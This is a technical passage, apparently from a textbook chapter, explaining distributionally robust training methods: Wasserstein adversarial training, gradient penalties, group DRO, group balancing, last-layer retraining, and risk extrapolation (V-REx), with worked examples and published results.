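Sinha and colleagues address the difficulty of the inner maximisation by fixing the price γ and letting the radius follow from it. They replace the loss at each training point z_0 by

φ_γ(θ; z_0) = max over z: [ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z_0)],

where c is the squared Euclidean distance between inputs, and is infinite if the labels differ. They then minimise the average of φ_γ over the training data.

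The subtracted cost makes the maximisation easier. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz with constant L′, the loss curves upwards by at most L′ in any direction. If γ is large enough that γc curves upwards by more than that, the difference ℓ − γc is strongly concave, and gradient ascent quickly finds its single peak. The Lipschitz condition requires a smooth network, so Sinha and colleagues use exponential linear units instead of ReLUs.

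Each training step draws an example, moves its input by gradient ascent on ℓ − γc, and updates θ using the gradient of the loss at the moved input. With 15 ascent steps per example, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, which is similar to other forms of adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues prove that, for large enough γ, the method approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on smooth nonconvex problems.

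The dual also provides a certificate. Because every γ gives an upper bound, the worst-case risk over all distributions within transport cost ρ of the true distribution is at most

γρ + average of φ_γ over the training data + a statistical error,

with high probability. Apart from the statistical error, the bound is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the moves that the maximisation chose. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical error can be too large to be useful for deep networks, and omit it from their plots. Applying the dual directly to a test set avoids this term, but the resulting guarantee covers only perturbations of those test examples.

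Their MNIST experiment compared this method with ERM, one-step and iterated fast-gradient training, and projected-gradient training. They set the radius for the other adversarial methods to the one theirs reached. All five networks classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under projected-gradient attacks in both the Euclidean and maximum norms, every adversarially trained network outperformed ERM, and the new method did best. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

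The advantage did not hold for large alterations. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between methods became less clear. In a separate comparison, networks trained against maximum-norm attacks withstood large attacks better, though their method still did better against small ones.

These attacks test models on the alterations that the methods train against. An experiment on balancing a pole on a moving cart comes closer to a distribution shift, because the physics changes at test time. Sinha and colleagues trained one agent normally and another with updates that replaced each next state with a nearby one that had a lower reward, with a penalty on the distance between the two states. An episode lasts at most 400 steps and ends early if the pole falls too far or the cart moves too far from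 its starting point. The table gives mean episode lengths over 1,000 trials.

| Test environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents averaged 400 steps in the three easier environments, which had a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The gains in the harder environments are large. But both agents chose their actions from a small table indexed only by the pole's angle and its rate of change, and the comparison includes no other robust method.

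### Input-gradient penalties in neural networks

Penalties on input gradients predate this theory by decades. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added a term to the training loss that depends on the network's derivatives with respect to its input. They aimed to make the network's output insensitive to small changes in the input. The method is called double backpropagation because one backward pass finds the input gradient and a second finds how the penalty on that gradient changes with the weights. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models* (2017) notes that researchers have rediscovered variants of this method several times, and reports that these variants improve accuracy on image tasks, especially with little training data.

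The modern version in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) minimises

average loss + (λ/2) · average of ‖∇_x ℓ‖_*²,

where the norm is dual to the one that measures the attack. The square looks different from the unsquared penalties above, but it follows from the priced objective of Sinha and colleagues. If the loss is nearly linear around x_0 with gradient g, the best move maximises g·δ − γ‖δ‖², and the maximum is ‖g‖²/(4γ). A squared Euclidean gradient penalty with λ = 1/(2γ) is thus the first-order form of their method. It needs no inner search, which is its practical attraction.

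The approximation fails when the gradient at the training point doesn't describe how the loss changes across the attack radius. In the worked case, the hinge loss has zero gradient at margin 1.5, so the gradient penalty is zero at every radius. The W_∞ worst-case loss is also zero up to a radius of 1/6, but at a radius of 0.3 the margin falls to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.4.

Deep networks make such failures likely because their loss surfaces have many bends. Gao and colleagues bound the approximation error with one term for the curvature of the loss and another for training points within reach of a kink, where the gradient jumps. For a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, the approximation is accurate when the sample is much larger than the number of inputs times the number of hidden units. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, this product is 78,400, more than the 60,000 training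 images in MNIST, so the bound gives little assurance even for a small network.

A gradient penalty can also lower the gradient at the training points while leaving the loss steep nearby. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail even though harmful alterations exist, a problem known as gradient masking. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), which proposes a regulariser that needs less computation and avoids input gradients, checks for masking with adversarial examples built on other models. These were considerably less effective than examples built against the regularised network itself, the opposite of what masking would produce. The paper still reports a substantial difference from multi-step adversarial training at large radii. Multi-step training evaluates the loss away from the training point, so it can account for a rise that the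 gradient at that point does not reflect.

*DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the input gradient with the input at each layer, so that, to first order, changes at right angles to the input leave the loss unchanged. In its plots, a standard network's loss is fairly flat only along the direction of the input and changes markedly under other perturbations, while the regularised network's loss surface is smoother. The guarantee is still local because it depends on the gradient at the original input.

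### How the choice of distance affects the two examples

In the linear example, the W₂ worst case has an exact formula. If inputs move by δ, the prediction error changes by a·δ, where a = (a₁, a₂) are the weights. The root of the worst-case mean squared error is therefore at most

√(mean squared error) + ε‖a‖_*,

and the adversary attains this bound by moving inputs in proportion to their current errors. With the Euclidean distance, pooled least squares scores 0.97 + 0.94ε and "predict X1" scores 3.87 + ε, so pooled least squares is better at every radius. The optimal rule does not switch to X1 as the radius grows. Its weights shrink, and from a radius of about 6.1 it predicts 0 for every input.

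If the distance instead allows only X2 to move, the penalty is ε|a₂|, and "predict X1" becomes the optimal rule once the radius reaches √15, or about 3.87. But choosing this distance requires knowing in advance that X2 is the unreliable feature.

Colored MNIST behaves similarly. Suppose every digit contains a fully bright pixel, and changes are measured by the maximum norm over the red and green channels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For any radius below 0.5, a classifier can still recover the original colour by checking which channel has the higher maximum. Its worst-case error on the pooled training data is then 15%, the same as its ordinary error, and no classifier has a lower ordinary error. Perfect adversarial training at these radii would therefore select the colour classifier. At a radius of 0.5 or more, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform picture, so no classifier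 can do better than a constant guess in the worst case. If the distance is instead zero between recoloured versions of the same image and infinite between all other pairs, the colour classifier has a worst-case error of 100%, while the shape classifier's remains 25%.

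## Worst-case risk over known groups

Group DRO is for training data that come with group labels, such as the hospital that took each scan. Suppose the training distribution is a mixture of m groups, and R_g(f) is the risk of predictor f in group g. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, with weights q_1, …, q_m that are non-negative and sum to 1. Training solves

minimise over f: max over q of Σ q_g R_g(f).

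The worst mixture is always a single group. For a fixed predictor, the group risks are m fixed numbers, and Σ q_g R_g is a weighted average of them. An average cannot exceed the largest of its numbers, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight. With risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, an even mixture has a risk of 0.3, while the third group alone has a risk of 0.6. The objective is therefore

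minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f).

A group's size has no effect on this maximum, so a group of 56 images counts as much as a group of thousands.

### Raising the weights of high-loss groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an online algorithm that updates the group weights q and the model parameters θ in turn. Each step takes an example from some group g, computes its loss ℓ, and makes two changes:

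1. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
2. Replace θ by θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

Here η_q and η_θ are step sizes. The first update moves weight towards groups with high losses, and the second is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's current weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.0, and both weights are updated at every step with η_q = 0.1. The second group's weight rises to 0.69 after 10 steps and 0.98 after 50. In actual training, as θ improves on that group, its loss falls and its weight stops growing.

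An earlier algorithm selected the group with the highest average loss at every iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their algorithm changes the group weights gradually to avoid sudden switches between groups. For convex losses, they prove that the worst-group risk of the parameters averaged over T steps approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, with a bound that grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The algorithm's running time is within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

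### Why large networks need strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an attribute predicts the label for most training examples but not all. They treated each combination of label and attribute as a separate group.

- Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
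- CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with the label "entailment".

They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, on the third. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

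| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong norm penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong norm penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
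| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than one point on MultiNLI. These networks are large enough to fit every training example. If every training loss is close to zero, the average loss and the largest group loss are too, so a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The poor test results come from the difference between training and test accuracy, which is small on average but large in the rare groups. Group DRO cannot correct this because it compares only training losses.

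Waterbirds fits this account less well. Group DRO gained 17 points there, even though both networks classified every training image correctly. Two objectives can share the same set of best solutions and still lead training to different solutions in that set.

Strong regularisation stops the network from fitting all the training data, and ERM and group DRO then produce different models. Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight of the squared-norm penalty on the parameters from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. ERM then kept its average loss low by misclassifying most of the worst group, so its worst-group test accuracy fell. Group DRO fitted that group well in training and kept most of that accuracy on the test data. Its average test accuracy was at most 2.8 points below ERM's under the same regularisation. A stronger norm penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where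 the gain came from early stopping.

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds network, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of this gap to each group's risk, and minimised

max over g of [R_g(f) + C/√n_g],

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the user tunes. At C = 2, the best value on their validation data, the added term is 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The smaller group must therefore reach a lower training loss before the two count as equal. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%.

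### Group DRO as a weighted average of risks

At its solution, group DRO behaves like ERM with particular weights on the groups. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a version of this for training domains, with a constant baseline r_e subtracted from each domain's risk:

minimise over f: max over e of [R_e(f) − r_e].

Setting all the baselines to zero gives group DRO. Other baselines can stop a noisy domain, where every predictor has high risk, from determining the maximum.

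The proof rewrites the problem with an extra variable M: minimise M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every e. The Lagrangian is

M + Σ λ_e (R_e(f) − r_e − M), with λ_e ≥ 0.

Under standard regularity conditions, the derivatives of the Lagrangian are zero at the solution. The derivative with respect to M gives Σ λ_e = 1, so the multipliers are weights, and the derivative with respect to f gives Σ λ_e ∇R_e(f) = 0. The robust solution is therefore a stationary point of the weighted average Σ λ_e R_e(f), and only domains that attain the maximum can have positive weight. The baselines are constants, so they affect the weights but not the form of the result.

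A stationary point need not be a minimum, but Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and a convex, compact model family, the robust solution minimises the risk for some distribution in the ambiguity set. They also give a non-convex example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them generally requires solving the robust problem.

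In the linear example, the rule a₁X1 + a₂X2 has mean squared error

s(1 − a₁ − a₂)² + s(1 − a₂)² + a₂².

This never decreases as s grows, so the domain with s = 20 always has the highest training risk. Group DRO therefore puts all its weight on that domain and returns its least-squares rule, with coefficients of 1/21 on X1 and 20/21 on X2.

| Mean squared error | s = 10 (training) | s = 20 (training) | s = 20, X2 held at 0 |
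|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.92 | 0.957 | 37.6 |
| Group DRO | 0.93 | 0.952 | 38.1 |
| Predict X1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Group DRO relies slightly more on X2 than pooled least squares does, which lowers the worst training risk by about 0.005. The rule "predict X1" has a worst training risk of 20 but the lowest error when X2 is held at zero.

Baselines do not solve the problem. One choice sets r_e to the variance of Y in the domain, which is 2s, so that a rule scores better the more variance it explains. The domain with s = 10 then attains the maximum, and the solution puts 10/11 of its weight on X2. For any choice of baselines, the weight on X2 lies between 10/11 and 20/21, because any mixture of the two domains gives the same least-squares rule as a single domain with s between 10 and 20. A later extension goes beyond such mixtures by allowing negative domain weights.

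The choice of groups matters just as much on Colored MNIST. If the groups are the two training domains, the colour classifier has a worst-group error of 20% and the shape classifier 25%, so group DRO selects colour. If the groups instead separate images whose colour matches the label from the rest, group DRO selects shape, as restricted reweighting did with the same groups. Group DRO avoids a spurious feature when some group contains the examples on which the feature fails, and a user usually has to know the feature to define that group.

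### Balancing the groups

If group DRO amounts to a weighted average, choosing the weights in advance takes less computation. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of giving every group equal influence. Group reweighting samples small groups more often, while group subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The researchers also tested balancing classes without using group labels. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In CivilComments, their fourth dataset, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether it mentions certain identities, such as a religion.

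| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO has the highest average, 80.5% against 78.8% for group subsampling, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO.

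Much of group DRO's original gain over ERM on the image datasets came from how the ERM baseline was tuned. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, group DRO beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. In this wider search, the differences were 2 and 7 points. On MultiNLI, the advantage hardly changed, falling from 11 points to 10.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because negation is a mild shortcut. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier needs other features too, and the data lost by balancing may hurt more than the balancing helps. But lost data cannot be the whole explanation. Subsampling keeps about 4% of the pairs in MultiNLI and 5% of the images in Waterbirds, yet it does better than group DRO on Waterbirds.

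Reweighting and subsampling also respond differently to regularisation. On linearly separable data, unregularised logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Multiplying the weights of those examples by positive numbers does not move the boundary, but removing some of them can. Deep networks followed the same pattern. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that equalising group sizes lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails. In such data, larger groups tend to contain more extreme examples, which can strongly affect the boundary.

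### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network with ERM on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds often changed its predictions.

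Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, keeps all the layers of an ERM network except the last. It fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights helps remove unnecessary features from the classifier. The researchers repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

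| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The method roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set. The comparison is not fully controlled because it takes the group DRO scores on the first three datasets from Sagawa and colleagues' published results.

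Retraining on new data matters because a network's features separate its own training examples better than new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data to retrain the last layer worked significantly less well. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) addresses the same problem by training the features on one part of the training data and the classifier on the other.

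The features can also be inadequate. Kirichenko and colleagues tested images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the object was a car or a truck, they could recover it accurately from the features if the digit's correlation with the label in training was 95% or 99%, but not if it was 100%.

### Inferring the groups

Group labels are expensive, so several methods try to infer them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly with ERM, then trains a second network on data in which the examples the first one misclassified are repeated many times. It assumes that a briefly trained network learns the shortcut first, so its mistakes come mostly from groups where the shortcut fails. CVaR also gives more weight to examples with high losses, but it reselects them throughout training. Liu and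 colleagues found that their fixed list worked substantially better than CVaR.

Just Train Twice reports that its method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO across four tasks. The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the method closed less than a tenth of the gap, averaging 74.1% against 73.5% for ERM and 80.5% for group DRO. Reweighting classes, which needs no second network, averaged 76.2%.

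A few group labels help more. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute as a method that trains a model on a small labelled set to predict groups, then runs group DRO on the predicted groups. In the results Kirichenko and colleagues compiled, the method's worst-group accuracy was within 2.4 points of group DRO's on all four datasets.

All of these methods use group labels at least to choose settings on validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. For ERM, the drop was 15.6 points, more than twice the gap between ERM and group DRO.

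### Group-robust training of language models

Language model training has natural groups, such as text sources during pretraining and groups of users during later tuning. The overfitting problem is also less severe in pretraining, because a model cannot predict every next word with certainty. Its training loss therefore stays above zero, and reducing the loss in one domain can raise it in another.

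DoReMi (2023) uses group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source. According to *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025), which compares its own method with DoReMi, a small model is trained with group DRO, and the resulting weights determine the data mixture for a larger model. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) adds that DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss, which is the small model's loss minus that of a reference model, and averages the domain weights over training. The reference loss acts as the baseline r_e in Arjovsky and colleagues' result. Without it, sources that are hard for any model to predict could receive most of the weight. The 2026 paper mainly criticises DoReMi for the compute it needs, since the weights may settle only after the small model has processed a large part of the corpus.

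*GRAPE* (2025) takes the worst case over target tasks instead of text sources. It adjusts the pretraining mixture to favour the tasks that are improving most slowly. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies group DRO to social bias, grouping sentences by the words they contain. For example, sentences with gendered language form one group and sentences with religious terms form another.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with a loss ℓ_DPO on each pair, and its average can hide poor results for smaller groups of people. The survey *RLHF* (2025) gives a group-robust version:

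minimise over θ: max over w of Σ w_g E_g[ℓ_DPO(θ)] + λ KL(π_θ‖π_0).

The weights w range over all mixtures of demographic groups, and the last term penalises departure from the initial model π_0. The survey reports that, on the Open-Opinions benchmark, this method reduced the difference in preference loss between the best and worst groups by 34% compared with ordinary DPO, with the same average win rate. The figure is second-hand, and it does not by itself show that the worst group improved, since a higher loss in the best group would also reduce the difference.

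In preference tuning, the worst case can also be defined over shifts in the distribution of preferences, without group labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes this approach and reports that its two algorithms remain effective under such shifts.

Group DRO, like other forms of DRO, is sensitive to outliers. To address this when training one model to imitate several others, *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines DRO with methods from robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. One such method, median-of-means, divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme losses cannot determine the result.

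## Equal risk across domains, and robustness beyond their mixtures

Group DRO protects only against mixtures of the training domains. On Colored MNIST, colour therefore agrees with the label on 80% to 90% of the images in every mixture, but on only 10% in the test domain. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduces, takes the worst case over a larger set. The domain weights q_1, …, q_m still sum to 1, but each may fall as low as a chosen number q_min, which can be negative:

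minimise over f: max over q of Σ q_e R_e(f), with Σ q_e = 1 and every q_e ≥ q_min.

For a fixed predictor, the worst case gives weight q_min to every domain except the one with the highest risk, which gets the rest. The objective is therefore

(1 − m q_min) · max R_e(f) + q_min · Σ R_e(f).

Setting q_min to 0 gives group DRO. If q_min is instead −1 and two domains have risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the worst-case weights are −1 and 2. The weighted risk is then −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, whereas no mixture of the two domains can exceed 0.4. The risk rises by 0.2 from the first domain to the second, and these weights extrapolate that rise by another 0.2.

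On Colored MNIST, a weight of 2 on the 80% domain and −1 on the 90% domain gives an extrapolated domain in which colour agrees with the label 70% of the time. The colour classifier has an error of 30% there, while the shape classifier stays at 25%. If risk is measured by error rate, MM-REx selects the shape classifier once q_min is below −0.5. At q_min = −7, the ambiguity set contains the test domain, because 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%.

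A weight of −9 would give an agreement of −10%, which no dataset can have. Negative probabilities arise when the weighted sum subtracts more of some kind of example than the other domains supply. The sum still gives a risk value, but no real domain corresponds to it, so a very low q_min trains the model against impossible data. Subtracting a convex risk can also make the objective non-convex, so convergence results for group DRO apply here only where the extrapolated risks stay convex.

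### Why a higher training risk can help

Making risks more equal can raise the risk in an easy domain. The same paper illustrates the benefit with a model that guesses whether an item is costly or cheap. Suppose that mistaking a costly item for a cheap one has a loss of 4, the opposite mistake has a loss of 1, and costly items make up 30% of one training domain and 40% of the other. Always guessing "costly" gives risks of 0.7 and 0.6. ERM and group DRO both choose this rule, but its risk is 1 in a domain with no costly items. Guessing "cheap" at random one time in five, and "costly" otherwise, has a risk of 0.8 whatever the share of costly items. A learner that requires equal risks chooses this second rule, which raises the risk in both training domains but lowers the worst case over all possible shares from 1 to 0.8.

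This is covariate shift with a model too limited to predict well everywhere. Equalising risks can also help with a different problem, a rule that depends on a spurious feature, because such a rule tends to do better in some training domains than in others.

### V-REx and the chi-squared ball over domains

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) replaces the worst case with a penalty on the variance of the risks:

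minimise over f: average of R_e(f) + λ · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

The original version sums the risks instead of averaging them, which only rescales λ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx was simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

V-REx looks like a separate idea, but Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, connect it to DRO. They take a chi-squared ball over domain weights, as Hu and colleagues did over categories of examples, but allow the weights to be negative:

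(1/m) Σ (m q_e − 1)² ≤ r.

With no lower limit on the weights, the standard-deviation formula is exact at every radius:

worst-case risk = mean of the risks + √r · standard deviation of the risks.

For risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A radius of 9 gives 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, with weights of −1 and 2. MM-REx gave the same value and weights with q_min = −1.

Xie and colleagues use this penalty in a method they call risk variance penalization (RVP), which they describe as equivalent to MM-REx. The equivalence is exact for two domains, with √r = 1 − 2q_min, but not for three or more. For example, a predictor with risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 has the same mean and maximum as one with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so MM-REx scores them equally. Their standard deviations are 0.141 and 0.163, so RVP favours the first. Xie and colleagues prove only that, for each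 predictor, some radius between two bounds reproduces the MM-REx value, and this radius can differ between predictors.

V-REx uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, and the difference affects training. The gradient of the V-REx objective is a weighted sum of the domains' gradients, with weights

q_e = (1 + 2λ (R_e − R̄)) / m,

where R̄ is the mean risk. The weight is negative for any domain whose risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the mean, and a training step then tends to raise that domain's risk. With risks of 0.2 and 0.4 and λ = 15, the weights are −1 and 2. If the risks move closer, to 0.29 and 0.31, the V-REx weights become 0.35 and 0.65, while those of MM-REx and RVP stay at −1 and 2. V-REx therefore acts like DRO over a ball that shrinks as the risks converge. Its gradient changes smoothly, which may explain its more stable training, but a finite λ generally leaves some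 gap between the risks. A penalty on the standard deviation can close the gap completely.

Xie and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing λ, the weight of the RVP penalty. If the training domains are random draws from a population, the mean of their risks plus λ standard deviations is approximately an upper confidence bound on the average risk over that population. For 97.5% confidence with m training domains, λ is 1.96/√m. With two domains this gives 1.39, which is too small for Colored MNIST. The colour classifier has a mean error of 15% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so RVP selects the shape classifier only when λ exceeds 2. The rule gives too small a weight here because it is designed to guard against sampling too few domains, not against a reversal of the colours.

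On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, models trained on three domains using the rule with λ = 1.13 had worst-domain accuracy 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than models trained with ERM. The standard deviations between repeated runs were 0.6 to 2.4 points, so these gains are weak evidence that the rule improves on ERM.

### When equal risks identify the causes of Y

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives two theorems about predictors whose risks are exactly equal across domains. Under certain conditions, the one with the lowest risk uses only the causes of Y. Both theorems assume that the inputs include all of these causes, that domains differ through interventions on the inputs but never on Y, and that Y is equally hard to predict from its causes whatever their values.

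The first theorem shows that, in linear models with Gaussian noise and squared error, only the causal coefficients give equal risk in all domains. For each input variable, it requires three domains that fix the variable at different values. Suppose a predictor has the wrong coefficient on at least one input, and let x be the value at which the last such input in the causal order is fixed. None of the other inputs with wrong coefficients depends on this one, so x enters the prediction error multiplied by a nonzero constant, and the risk is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the risk cannot be equal in all three domains. With ten inputs, the theorem needs thirty such domains, far more than the three or four in common benchmarks.

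The second theorem applies to any model and to any loss that is lowest only when the predicted distribution of Y is the true one. It requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, which means infinitely many domains. The paper offers it as insight into the method, not as a practical guarantee.

The principle requires low average risk as well as equal risk across domains. Xie and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST to reach the same prescribed risk in both training domains, without trying to make that risk low. The networks ignored the digits and relied on colour, predicting the label it indicated at one stage of training and the opposite label at another.

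The paper's experiments with simulated robots come closer to the intended use. Each agent observed a noisy version of the robot's state and a noise-free copy of part of it. The two training domains multiplied this copy by 1 and 2, and the test domain multiplied it by 3, continuing the change seen in training. On both test tasks, V-REx outperformed ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which compares optimal classifiers instead of risks.

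### Noise mistaken for poor fit

The linear example breaks the assumptions of both theorems because the noise in Y differs between domains, and no predictor based on the cause X1 can avoid this noise.

| Rule | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 20 | Variance of the two risks | Risk at s = 10 with X2 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict X1 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Group DRO (20/21 of the weight on X2) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 19.1 |
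| Predict X2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

The spurious rule from group DRO has a lower average risk and a lower variance of risk across domains than "predict X1", so its V-REx objective is lower at every λ. As λ grows, the V-REx solution moves towards "predict X2", the only linear rule with equal risks in the two domains.

The risk of "predict X2" is 1 for every s, and s is the only thing that varied in training, so in one sense V-REx does what it was designed to do. The training risks give no sign that the relation between X2 and Y could change. If the noise in X2 had varied instead, any weight on X2 would have made the risks unequal, and V-REx with a large λ would have chosen "predict X1".

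In general, V-REx cannot distinguish noise from underfitting. A high risk in one hospital may mean that the model relies on features that fail there, or that the hospital's scans are too blurred for any model to do better. In the second case, the only way to equalise the risks is to make the predictions for the other hospitals worse.

One proposed remedy is to subtract baselines from the risks, as with group DRO. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tried the variance of Y as the baseline and measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients. In one task where the noise in Y varied, this reduced V-REx's error on the non-causal inputs from 19.15 to 1.04, still above IRM's 0.10. In tasks where only the noise in the effects of Y varied, V-REx had errors of at most 0.008 without a baseline and up to 1.42 with one.

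The linear example suggests why this baseline fails. The variance of Y is 2s, which is also the risk of always predicting 0. After subtraction, that useless rule scores zero in both domains, so a heavy penalty on unequal scores favours it. The right baseline would be s, the variance of the noise that remains once X1 is known. With s subtracted instead, "predict X1" scores zero in both domains and is the best rule with equal scores. But measuring s requires knowing which input is the cause.

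With large networks, the timing of the penalty also matters. If the penalty is strong from the start, a network can satisfy it with constant predictions before learning any useful features. If it comes after the network has memorised the training data, it gives almost no signal, for the same reason that group DRO needed strong regularisation. On Colored MNIST, the best results came from raising λ after roughly 100 passes through the data, when the network had learned useful features but had not begun to memorise. The paper suggests raising λ when overfitting begins, but bases this hypothesis on that one task.

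When labels contain no noise, unequal risks are a more reliable sign of a poor fit. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) predicted how much energy simulated materials store when stretched, using labels from a deterministic simulation. V-REx, IRM and a gradient-based method each did better than ERM in most cases, though not consistently across types of shift.

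### Anchor regression

Anchor regression penalises differences in mean error instead of differences in risk. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed it for linear prediction with an anchor A, an observed variable that no other variable in the system influences. The anchor can be a domain label. Write P_A(Z) for the best linear prediction of Z from A. If A is a domain label and the variables have mean zero overall, P_A replaces each prediction error with the average error in its domain. The method solves

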